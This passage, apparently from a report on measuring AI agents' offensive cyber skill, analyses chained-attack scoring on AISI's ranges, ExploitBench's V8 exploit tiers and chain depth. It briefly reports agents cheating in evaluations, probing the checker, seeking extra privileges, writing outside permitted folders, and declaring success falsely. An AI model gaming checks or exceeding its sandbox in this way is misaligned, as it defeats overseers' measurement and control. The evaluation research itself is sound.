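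Wan then measured how much the score changes with explanation. GLM-5.3, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each attempted 30 tasks under three conditions, with a limit of 40 turns. In every condition, the server provided a catalogue of its functions and field names after login.

| Extra information | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 90 |
| A general hint about where to find the workflow rules and what kinds of precondition to expect | 14 of 90 |
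| A guide to the workflow, including its field conventions and the order of the draft steps | 76 of 90 |

The flaws and the turn limit were the same with and without the guide. The models could evidently complete most of these attacks once they knew the procedure, so they scored low without the guide mainly because they had trouble working it out. Grok 4.7 also stopped without sending any requests in 26 of its 60 attempts without the guide, which contributed to the low scores. All 30 tasks share one server design, so one guide fits them all. A guide for a varied collection of real systems would probably help less.

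A smaller experiment changed only whether the agent could look up a module's name. The agent had to make a background program run that module. Without the name, the three models failed all 18 attempts, although they logged in, submitted jobs and read the results correctly. They guessed 67 wrong names in total. When the server listed its installed modules, the models succeeded in all 18 attempts, within six turns. An evaluator who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the agents could not chain the steps, because the module's name was all they lacked.

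*RangeFactory* (2026) reports a similar effect in attacks across three machines. The model Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of the attacks when given the least information about the task, 20.1% when given a middle level of information and 55.7% when given the most.

### Starting each stage with the earlier ones done

Evaluators can also divide a chain by stage. In a *checkpoint design*, the agent starts each stage with all earlier stages already completed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) separates web exploitation, which gains the first foothold, from post-exploitation, which spreads from that foothold to other machines. The boundary between the two seems a natural place to divide a chain.

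At Marlow Tiles, the agent would start the first stage on the Internet and have to find the account password. In the second stage, it would receive the password and have to get through the gateway. In the third, it would start inside the network and have to read the payroll records. An agent that cannot find the password would still be tested on the gateway.

Suppose that an agent succeeds at the three stages at rates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. These numbers are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. If success at one stage had no bearing on success at the next, and the conditions were otherwise identical, the agent should complete the whole chain at this rate:

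0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504

Suppose the agent completes the chain in 20% of its attempts when it starts from the Internet. Its stage scores predict a success rate of 50.4%, so it succeeds only about 40% as often as predicted (0.20 ÷ 0.504 ≈ 0.40).

One possible reason for the gap is that the agent chains steps poorly. It may obtain the password without realising that the gateway accepts it, an inference that the second checkpoint makes unnecessary. But an agent that fully understands the chain could show the same gap.

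The agent could lose context, because a full attempt produces a much longer history than a single stage. The password may have dropped out of the model's working text by the time the agent needs it. Liu and colleagues give this as one reason the open models in PACEbench failed at blended and chained tasks. Those models could hold between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens and often exceeded the limit.

The agent could also run out of budget. If each of three stages allows 40 turns when tested separately and the full chain also allows 40, the agent has a third as many turns per stage in the full attempt. Giving the full attempt the combined budget removes this difference, but evaluators should still check why each attempt ended. Of the 216 default Codex runs on AgentXploit-Bench, only 29 ran out of tokens. Another 92 ended because Codex declared itself finished without having succeeded, usually with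 tokens left.

Finally, an agent started from a checkpoint may begin in a different state from one that reached the same point by itself. Evaluators tend to prepare a clean checkpoint, with a stable connection and a working password. An agent that gets there by itself may have crashed a service, locked an account or gained a connection that keeps dropping. It also has everything else it found along the way, whereas the checkpoint supplies only the password the agent needs.

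The predicted rate is uncertain because success at one stage often correlates with success at another. AgentXploit-Bench provides an example, although its modes separate finding a path from exploiting it rather than one stage from the next. On indirect paths, the success rates were 59.0% for analysis and 71.8% for exploitation, which multiply to a predicted end-to-end rate of about 42%. The observed rate was 59.0%. In the first run, the system exploited every indirect path it found, so the paths it missed may have been the ones that were also hard to exploit. With only 13 indirect paths, chance may also have contributed. A ratio of observed to predicted success near or above 1 does not prove that an agent chains well, because this correlation can hide losses between stages.

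Evaluators can find the cause of a gap by changing one condition at a time. They can save the state the agent itself reached at Marlow's gateway and restart from there with a fresh budget. They can also replace the single password with the agent's full, unsorted notes. If the agent gets through with the password alone but fails with the notes, starting from the same state with the same budget, it probably has trouble recognising which of its findings fits the next step.

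## Scoring progress along an attack path the evaluator planted

Most attempts at a long chain stop before the goal. Evaluators who planted the path know its steps, so they can record how far each attempt got. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) scores agents this way on The Last Ones, a simulated company network it has used to compare more than a dozen models.

The planted attack has 32 steps and crosses about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with no login details but already has access to the network, so the test doesn't cover gaining that access. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent must find weaknesses, steal credentials and move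 between machines until it reaches a protected database.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain that the agent learns only whether it has completed the whole task and gets no signal of partial progress. The test therefore still measures some discovery, because a message confirming each step would tell the agent which of its findings belonged to the chain.

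### Steps, milestones and completion

Evaluators can score a single run by the number of planted steps the agent completed, the furthest step it reached, or whether it reached the goal (end-to-end completion). For several runs, AISI usually reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reached the goal. McFadyen and colleagues divide the number of completed steps by 32, so an agent that completes 16 scores 0.5.

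A *milestone* is a group of steps that the evaluator scores as one stage of the attack. The Last Ones has nine milestones according to McFadyen and colleagues' appendix, but their main text calls each of the 32 steps a milestone.

Grouping steps into milestones makes the score depend less on how finely the evaluators divided the attack. Suppose the evaluators of the Marlow Tiles network count its three weaknesses as one step each. An agent that finds the password and gets stuck at the gateway completes one step of three, or 33%. If the evaluators split finding the password into five smaller steps and leave the others whole, the same agent completes five of seven, or 71%. With one milestone per weakness, it gets one milestone of three either way. But two agents several steps apart can get the same milestone score.

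### Results on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to finish The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts, The Decoder reported.

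AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The same post reports that GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, without explaining the change from 2.

In July AISI published results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in 10 attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The most capable US models reached 28.5 steps on average, and the best completion rates were 6 and 7 out of 10.

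The Last Ones is an easy target because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A step counts the same whether the agent takes it quietly or noisily. AISI has since built harder ranges, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The hardest, Zero Energy, has no planted path, so its evaluators have no list of steps to count.

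Cooling Tower, AISI's other range with a planted path, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), but it went unsolved for longer. Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April, and GPT-5.5 failed soon afterwards. The newer Mythos checkpoint then finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

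The April failure is little evidence about whether Mythos Preview could attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, according to AISI. The Decoder reports the same of GPT-5.5. When an agent fails early on any ordered path, evaluators can't tell whether it could have completed the later stages unless they also test those separately. Steps on different ranges also aren't equivalent, since the newer checkpoint finished the 32-step attack twice as often as the seven-step one.

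### What the average hides

An average of 22 steps might suggest that Mythos Preview usually got about two-thirds of the way. But three of its ten runs reached the end. If each of those counts as 32 steps, the other seven averaged:

(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) ÷ 7 = 124 ÷ 7 ≈ 17.7

The typical unfinished run therefore stopped about four steps short of the average. The last column below shows the same calculation for four models.

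| Model | Runs finished | Average step, all runs | Average step, unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 22 | 17.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 15.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April) | 0 of 10 | 16 | 16 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 11 | 11 |

Kimi K3 ranks above Opus 4.6 on the overall average because of one run, without which it would rank slightly below. Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from completed runs. The lead shrinks from six steps to less than two when only unfinished runs count, though this comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview because it removes the model's three best runs and none of Opus 4.6's.

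A model that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average as Mythos Preview but would never finish. The difference matters to an attacker who can try again. An attacker with a 30% chance per attempt would finish at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures.

Averages also make progress look smoother than it is. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer Mythos checkpoint's average levelled off below the maximum before the token budget ran out. Its runs may have stopped at very different steps, because a flat average can combine finished runs, which have no steps left to add, with runs stuck much earlier.

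The average also does not show why a run stopped. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI tested, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. AISI notes that such a record cannot distinguish a model that lacks the skill for one particular step from one that cannot sustain a long operation. In the terms used for Marlow, GLM-5.2 may have missed the next link, found it without seeing where it fitted, or tried it and failed. Somebody would have to read the transcripts to find out which of these happened.

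### Skipped steps and other routes

A step count works best when every agent follows the planted path in order. Suppose an agent at Marlow Tiles never opens the leaking error page, but instead guesses another account's weak password, gets through the gateway and reads the payroll records. The attack has succeeded, but its score depends on how the scoring rule treats the skipped step.

| Scoring rule | Score |
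|---|---|
| Planted steps completed | 2 of 3 |
| Furthest step reached | 3 of 3 |
| Steps completed in unbroken order from the start | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end completion | Yes |

AISI's April post gives the steps that models "completed", while the joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives the step that each model "reached". These measures match only if agents skip no steps. The same uncertainty affects the calculation for Mythos Preview. If each of its three finished runs had skipped four steps and the count had excluded them, the seven unfinished runs would have averaged 19.4 steps instead of 17.7.

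Evaluators sometimes leave shortcuts by accident. Liu and colleagues had to repair one in PACEbench before testing any models. On Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let agents disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first taking over the outer ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A similar fault on a range with a planted path would let an agent skip the opening steps. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to check a high step count against what the agent did.

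Progress can also carry over from one attempt to the next. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that built on another model's progress, which saved it time and money. If evaluators do not fully reset a range between runs, the later agent's step count includes the earlier agent's work.

One remedy is to score what the agent has gained, regardless of how. At Marlow, an automatic check could give credit as soon as the agent holds any valid company account, so the agent that guessed a password would get full marks. This turns the list of steps into something closer to the attack graphs with AND and OR nodes, where several links can lead to the same fact. *CyScenarioBench* explains that the security firm Irregular builds its scenarios around attack trees that record each step's preconditions and dependencies. But even a tree gives credit only for routes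 its designers thought of. An agent that finds a different route has given better evidence of discovery than one that follows the planted path, but it may get a lower score.

### Does skill at single tasks predict completion?

AISI also tests models on isolated tasks, each of which exercises a skill such as web exploitation or reverse engineering (working out how a program works from its compiled form). The Decoder reports expert-level success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI's April post gave Mythos Preview 73%, so a gap of a few points between models means little.

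GPT-5.4 succeeded on expert tasks about three-quarters as often as Mythos Preview. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview finished three of its ten April runs and GPT-5.4 finished none.

Part of this contrast comes from the choice of score. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on the range, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview, and looks far behind only when the score is whether it finished the whole chain. Finishing requires every necessary step to work, so a modest advantage at each step can become a large advantage in finishing a long chain.

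The open-weight models are better evidence, because AISI matched them with closed models that did about equally well on isolated tasks. GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but on The Last Ones it got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks but fell behind Sonnet 4.5 on the range. The matches on isolated tasks held when AISI used more tasks and raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, so the lower limit probably did not cause them. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

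By May the isolated tasks hardly distinguished the leading models. AISI's suite had six tasks that it estimated would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the token limit. But AISI reported in the same post that the newer Mythos checkpoint failed to finish the range The Last Ones in four of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 failed in seven. The range's length may explain some of the difference, because it takes an expert 20 hours and the longest isolated task takes about 12.

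Irregular found a similar pattern in newer OpenAI models. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time on single tasks in network attack, and GPT-6 Astra 100%. The figures were 85% and 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, but 27% and 59% on multi-step scenarios. Weakness at evading detection might explain some of the scenario failures, since both models succeeded on only about half of the evasion tasks. But better evasion can't explain the improvement between models, because the evasion score barely changed while the scenario score more than doubled.

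Irregular reports in its account of CyScenarioBench that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or to recover from their own errors. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. If anything, the observation suggests that they overestimate it, because a test that hides such failures makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives the example of GLM-5.2, which often completed the initial exploration or an early exploit but did not solve any challenge in one suite. Kimi K3 did better, and Irregular credits it with keeping track of the state of the attack and recovering from failed approaches.

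Isolated tasks are therefore a reasonable way to identify models that are unlikely to get far along a chain, but a poor guide to which of the high-scoring models will finish one. The gap between performance on isolated tasks and on a range doesn't measure chaining ability alone, because a range also requires a different mix of skills and gives the agent many more chances to go wrong.

### Comparing a reported chain with a reference chain

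Evaluators who know the answer can also ask the agent to describe the chain, then compare its description with a reference, link by link. Liang and colleagues did a simple version of this by checking whether a reported path had a suitable entry point and the right sensitive operation.

A fuller comparison also includes the dependencies between weaknesses. In Marlow's reference chain, the gateway requires the password, and the backup folder requires the connection through the gateway. Suppose an agent names all three weaknesses but claims that the gateway and the folder both depend directly on the password. Its *recall* is 0.5 because it recovered only one of the two real dependencies, and its *precision* is 0.5 because only one of the two it reported is real. Counting steps would not reveal this misunderstanding, because an agent can take the right steps for the wrong reasons.

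*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) scores chains against references, but it tests whether an agent can reconstruct attacks that have already happened. The agent receives a defender's security logs, often hundreds of thousands of characters long, with no hint of what to look for. It must produce a graph of the processes, accounts, files and network connections in the attack, with a timeline and the evidence for each step. Of the 450 cases, 318 contain a single attack step, so only 132 test whether the agent can reconstruct a chain.

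The logs come from two public datasets. Claude Opus 4.8 drew each reference graph from the attacker's own logs, GPT-4o checked it against them, and security experts reviewed the graphs that passed. Another model, GLM-5.2, compares the agent's graph with the reference and gives five scores from 0 to 1:

- **Single-step** covers whether the agent identified who did what to which target.
- **Loose** covers whether it identified the steps of a multi-step attack, in any order.
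- **Strict** adds the order of the steps and which ones caused which.
- **Detail** covers the individual entities and the relationships between them.
- **Scenario** covers the overall story, including the method and the outcome.

The difference between the loose and strict scores comes closest to separating how well a system finds the links from how well it fits them together. DyLAN, a system of cooperating agents, got the highest loose score in the main comparison, 0.77, but a strict score of 0.62 with the same underlying model. CyberProvenance, which Chen and colleagues built, got the highest strict score, 0.65. It also reproduces suspected attack steps in an isolated environment and revises its graph when they fail, so its score doesn't measure log reading alone.

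The strict score can catch wrong links between correctly named programs. In one case, a Python program started a command shell, which then ran two other programs independently. The second changed a file's permissions. An agent system called AgentVerse named the right programs, but it attached the first directly to Python and made the second depend on the first, when the shell had started both.

Most systems did worse on multi-stage attacks than on single-stage ones. With GPT-5.6-Terra as the underlying model, CyberProvenance's average over the five scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73, and the average for CAMEL, a weaker system, fell from 0.65 to 0.35. AgentVerse's average stayed at 0.68. These scores are weaker evidence than an automatic check on a machine the agent has attacked, because they depend on one language model's judgement of graphs that another model largely wrote.

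Reconstruction also differs from discovery in what the agent has to work out. The logs record a chain in which every link has already worked. If somebody had robbed Marlow's payroll, the logs might show the account entering through the gateway and the backup folder opening a few minutes later. An investigator could use the timestamps to order these events and infer that the first made the second possible. An agent discovering the chain has to think of trying the leaked password at the gateway before anyone has shown that it works. It also has to set aside the other combinations that lead nowhere, most of which would never appear in a log.

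Reconstruction has its own difficulties, such as finding a few relevant entries among thousands of ordinary ones. A model's score on CyberClear therefore does not show whether it can discover chains.

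## Scoring how far an agent gets with a single flaw

A planted step, such as taking over a web server, contains its own chain of primitives, and an agent that gets only halfway through that chain gets no credit for the step. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides such a chain into 16 capabilities and checks each one separately. Many earlier tests recorded only whether the agent crashed the target program.

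The targets are 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly (a compact format for compiled programs) in Chrome and several other browsers. V8 is a hard target because it keeps a web page's objects in a walled-off region of memory, the V8 sandbox, so a flaw in the engine doesn't immediately expose the rest of the process. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a V8 flaw against the version in use, even if the flaw is already public.

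The agent receives a short description of the flaw, the patch that repairs it, the source code, and working copies of V8 with and without the repair, but no example exploit. Each model makes three attempts at every flaw, and each attempt lasts up to 300 turns. A turn is one round of reasoning plus one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of time or money because providers differ widely in speed and price.

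### Five tiers and how a program checks them

The tiers count down from 5, the easiest, to 1.

| Tier | Capabilities | What the agent has shown | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Coverage | 2 | Its input makes V8 run the code that the patch changed | A tool records which lines ran |
| 4. Triggering | 3 | Its input makes the flaw cause a visible fault | The vulnerable copy misbehaves and the repaired copy does not |
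| 3. Primitives inside the sandbox | 4 | It can locate and forge objects, and read and write chosen memory, within the sandbox | The agent's code must answer challenges that use fresh random values |
| 2. Primitives outside the sandbox | 5 | It can learn where parts of the program sit in memory, and read and write anywhere in the process | The same kind of challenge, with the random values outside the sandbox |
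| 1. Full control | 2 | It can redirect the program's execution and run code of its own | Execution must reach a random address, and the agent's code must set a random label that ordinary JavaScript cannot set |

To test reading, for example, the checker writes a random number into memory, gives the agent's code the number's location, and compares the code's answer with the number. An agent that merely claims to have read the memory gets no credit. The checker runs three rounds with new values and a new memory layout, and Lee and Brumley deliberately chose to give credit only if the exploit works in all three.

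They also used a program to check the records of 615 attempts for cheating. It found 429 submissions with a hard-coded memory address, which fails when the memory layout changes. It also flagged 19 cases in which agents looked for details of the checker or tried to gain extra privileges, and two in which they tried to write outside their permitted folder. None of this earned credit. The audit appears to have left out almost half of the attempts, since nine models making three attempts at each of 41 flaws would total 1,107.

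### Results by tier

A flaw counts towards a tier in this table if the agent showed at least one of that tier's capabilities in any of the three attempts. The last column counts only flaws where the agent ran its own code.

| Model | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
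| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On one flaw, GPT-5.5 showed 15 of the 16 capabilities, including redirecting the program's execution, but never ran its own code. A pass-or-fail test would give that attempt the same score as one by Haiku 4.5 that only reached the faulty line.

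Dividing each count by the one before it gives the rate of passing from one tier to the next.

| Step | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 5 to tier 4 | 37 of 41 (90%) | 27 of 41 (66%) | 23 of 40 (58%) | 24 of 41 (59%) |
| Tier 4 to tier 3 | 35 of 37 (95%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 16 of 23 (70%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Tier 3 to tier 2 | 21 of 35 (60%) | 2 of 13 (15%) | 0 of 16 (0%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
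| Tier 2 to running code | 18 of 21 (86%) | 0 of 2 | no cases | no cases |

Almost every attempt by the weaker models failed to escape the V8 sandbox, which is the step from tier 3 to tier 2. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the same results, calls this step a "capability cliff".

Leaving the sandbox was the hardest step for Mythos Preview too. Lee and Brumley's table shows that it built a primitive inside the sandbox on 35 flaws and got out on 21 of them, or 60%. They write that it faced no such barrier and put its chance of passing from tier 3 to tier 2 at "essentially 1", but they calculate that chance only for the 21 flaws on which it had already reached tier 2, which all but guarantees that result.

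These rates are based on the assumption that an agent reaches the tiers in order, which is only roughly true. Lee and Brumley say that each tier "strictly enables the next", but they also tell the agent that it needn't earn the lower capabilities first. In one successful attempt, Mythos Preview could read and write memory inside the sandbox before it made V8 crash.

The public leaderboard in Lee and Brumley's *Real exploitation is a ladder* lists the highest tier reached on each flaw, and it shows how much the order matters. It puts GPT-5.5 at tier 4 or better on 29 flaws, but the paper credits the model with a tier 4 capability on only 27. On the other two, the model apparently built a primitive without causing a visible fault. Of the 27, therefore, 11 went on to tier 3, which is 41% rather than 48%.

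For Mythos Preview, the leaderboard shows 22 flaws at tier 2 or better, one more than the paper's table. An attempt ends once the agent runs its own code, so the agent may have succeeded with one exploit without separately demonstrating any tier 2 capability. Including that flaw raises the rate of leaving the sandbox from 60% to 63%.

The rates also depend on which flaws are in the collection. The publicly available models did best on flaws in which the engine mistakes one type of WebAssembly data for another, and worse on flaws in the compiler that translates JavaScript while it runs. Compiler flaws produce wrong machine code, which often causes no crash, so the tier 4 checks can miss them. The type of flaw mattered less for Mythos Preview. Its 18 full exploits covered six of the WebAssembly flaws, three in the compiler and related parts, and nine from an older group.

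### The best of several attempts

A flaw counts in the main table if any of three attempts succeeds, so a model can get credit for a flaw on which it usually fails. Lee and Brumley chose this rule to measure the most a model can do.

Another of their tables records how many single attempts reached each tier, so the two can be compared for Mythos Preview.

| Mythos Preview | Best of three attempts | Single attempts |
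|---|---|---|
| Reached tier 3 | 35 of 41 flaws (85%) | 99 of 123 (80%) |
| Reached tier 2 | 21 of 41 flaws (51%) | 41 of 123 (33%) |
| Tier 3 to tier 2 | 21 of 35 (60%) | 41 of 99 (41%) |

In most single attempts that reached a primitive inside the sandbox, the model did not escape. Even on the 18 flaws it fully exploited, it succeeded in a median of two out of three attempts. An attacker who can retry in private may care mostly about the best result, but the lower success rate per attempt matters to one who has a single chance at a live target.

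The agent can also submit as many scripts as it likes within an attempt, and it keeps credit for every capability it has shown, even if later scripts can't reproduce it. One script might read memory and another write it, and the agent would get credit for both without combining them. A high capability count is therefore weak evidence that the agent can build a chain. Running its own code is much stronger evidence, because the checker restarts V8 for each submission and the exploit must be one self-contained script.

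One of the leaderboard's charts pools results even further, counting a capability if the model showed it on any flaw. On that chart, GPT-5.5, with Codex as its scaffold, and Mythos Preview both have all 16 capabilities, although GPT-5.5 fully exploited one flaw and Mythos Preview fully exploited 18.

### Coaching and scaffolds

Lee and Brumley repeated the test with automatic coaching. If an agent went 50 turns without submitting anything, a message told it to submit what it had. After three-quarters of the turns, another message told it to concentrate on the highest capability still within reach. If the agent stopped early, a third message told it to continue.

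Coaching raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 from 13 to 22. But the number on which it reached tier 2 fell from two to one, so coaching did not help it finish more chains. Some of the tier 3 gain may have come from the first message, since an agent gets no credit for a primitive it has built until it submits a script.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's tier 3 count fell from 16 to 8. It also reached the patched code on 29 flaws, down from 40, even though the patch shows where that code is. Failed connections to the model roughly tripled and cut attempts short, so the lower counts are not clear evidence that the messages confused it.

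With coaching, Mythos Preview left the sandbox on 27 flaws instead of 21 but ran its own code on 16 instead of 18, though the drop is probably noise. Cheng and colleagues report that it ran code on 21 different flaws across the two conditions, which means it succeeded on 13 in both, five only without coaching and three only with it. The combined count is higher because it covers six attempts at each flaw instead of three.

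The scaffold may matter more than the paper suggests. In the paper, Codex without coaching let GPT-5.5 fully exploit one flaw, at about a fifth of the usual cost, and Lee and Brumley conclude that the improvement is "real but small". The leaderboard also includes GPT-5.5 using Codex with coaching, which reached tier 3 or better on 32 flaws, reached tier 2 or better on 10, and ran its own code on two. Without Codex or coaching, the corresponding counts were 13, two and none. Much of the model's apparent limit at the sandbox therefore came from running it with a plain scaffold.

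The 300-turn limit also makes the scores harder to interpret. Lee and Brumley argue that the weaker models lacked the reasoning, rather than the turns, to get further, because the failed attempts did not cluster at 300. They add that each step up takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, but their averages don't show this. Mythos Preview first reached tier 3 after an average of 139 turns and tier 2 after 206. An attempt that first escapes the sandbox around turn 206 has fewer than 100 turns left to finish.

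### Newer models and newer flaws

By June 2026 the leaderboard listed Mythos Preview at 69% with coaching and 68% without, followed by GPT-5.5 in Codex with coaching at 41%. These percentages are shares of the 16 capabilities, averaged over the flaws. A blog post also called *ExploitBench* (2026) reported lower scores for Mythos Preview on 18 May, 9.90 and 9.55 capabilities out of 16 (62% and 60%).

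The model probably did not improve between the two dates. Epoch AI describes the leaderboard's measure as an average over attempts, which fits the lower scores. The higher scores probably combine the attempts at each flaw before averaging. OpenAI now scores its own models that way, and says this matches the public leaderboard better than its previous method.

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the newest scores. It also covers a separate test that OpenAI assembled, with 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026.

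| Model | Original 41 flaws | 20 newer flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | not reported |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the first column combines five attempts per flaw and gives full marks if any of them ran code. A score of 100% means Astra ran its own code at least once in five tries on every task. Comparing this score with leaderboard results from three attempts slightly favours Astra.

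Astra did not always exploit the intended flaw. In one task it received CVE-2023-6702 (CVE numbers identify publicly catalogued flaws) and failed to build a working exploit from it. It then recalled another flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used that one to run its code. The top-tier check confirms that the agent's code ran, regardless of which flaw it exploited. ExploitGym uses a language model to judge whether the agent exploited the intended flaw.

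*Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI built the newer test because of such contamination. The system card says that the newer flaws became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. But memory should not be taken as the only cause of the fall from 100% to 39%. The second column appears to be the share of attempts that ran code, with no partial credit, since 39% of 20 flaws is not a whole number. The newer test also covers official releases of Chrome, and some of the flaws it includes may not allow code execution.

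The turn limit can also affect scores on the newer test. OpenAI says the 300-turn limit lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 5.5%, and that the model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra has a large lead over both scores.

Companies now produce many of these scores themselves. Cheng and colleagues say that even for the original paper, Anthropic ran all the Claude models and passed the results and transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified them. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements, so the two accounts can't both be right as written.

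### What the agent knows before it starts

ExploitBench gives the agent the flaw and its patch, so it can't measure whether the agent would have found the flaw. Many of the patches also include a small test that triggers the flaw. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that tier 5, and sometimes tier 4, therefore mostly tests whether the agent can read a patch.

The agent's instructions also outline the chain by listing the capabilities it should try to show, and after each submission it learns which ones it has achieved. Agents on The Last Ones get no such signal. At Marlow Tiles, this would mean telling the agent that it needs a company account, then an internal connection, then an open folder, and confirming each one when the agent gets it. The agent would still have to obtain them, but it wouldn't have to work out the sequence.

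Working out how a particular flaw can yield each primitive is still difficult, and at least one result is hard to explain as copying. Public exploits for CVE-2023-6702, the flaw on which Astra failed, worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. There was no public description of the technique for the model to recall. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee had privately discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex.

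Lee and Brumley find that agents draw on general techniques from their training data. Random values and changing memory layouts prevent an agent from reusing a copied address, but it can still apply the usual methods for exploiting a given type of flaw. An agent can therefore climb several tiers by adapting a familiar sequence of primitives, without inventing a new one.

In many real attacks, completing every tier would be only one step. The test runs V8 in a small program outside the browser, and Cheng and colleagues compare full control of V8 to control of a single browser tab. Chrome isolates each tab from the rest of the computer, so an attacker who wants to control the computer usually needs a second flaw. ExploitBench doesn't test whether the agent can find that flaw or choose a suitable one from several.

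## Grading chain difficulty by depth

A chain's length depends on what counts as a link, since taking full control of the V8 JavaScript engine could be counted as one link or several. *Chain depth* is the number of dependent links on the shortest route from the starting point to the goal. A link is dependent if a later link, or the goal itself, needs its result. Scanning forty machines before breaking into one does not make the chain deeper.

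### How success falls with depth

Suppose that every link succeeds with the same probability p, that success at one link has no bearing on the next, and that the agent gets one try at each. It then completes a chain of depth d with probability:

P(d) = pᵈ

| Success per link | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Depth 16 | Depth 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
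| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |

Raising p from 95% to 99% adds about 15 percentage points at depth 4 and 53 at depth 32.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to software tasks, measuring length by the time a human would need instead of the number of links. If an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work, doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success, so 50% on a one-day task becomes 25% on a two-day task. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For an agent with p = 95%, the half-life is about 13.5 links, so it fails more often than not on chains of 14 links or more.

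### Counting links

The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. For a chain of d links, a 60% completion rate implies a success rate of 0.6 to the power 1/d per link. That is 98.4% for each of the range's 32 steps, or 94.5% for each of the nine milestones into which McFadyen and colleagues group those steps. Someone who mistook 94.5% for the success rate per step would predict that the agent finishes 16% of the time.

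Published step counts are also hard to compare. AISI describes a real attack that chained five steps to let an ordinary user of a misconfigured system reach other users' data. We can't tell from this count alone whether the chain was deeper than one that crosses three machines.

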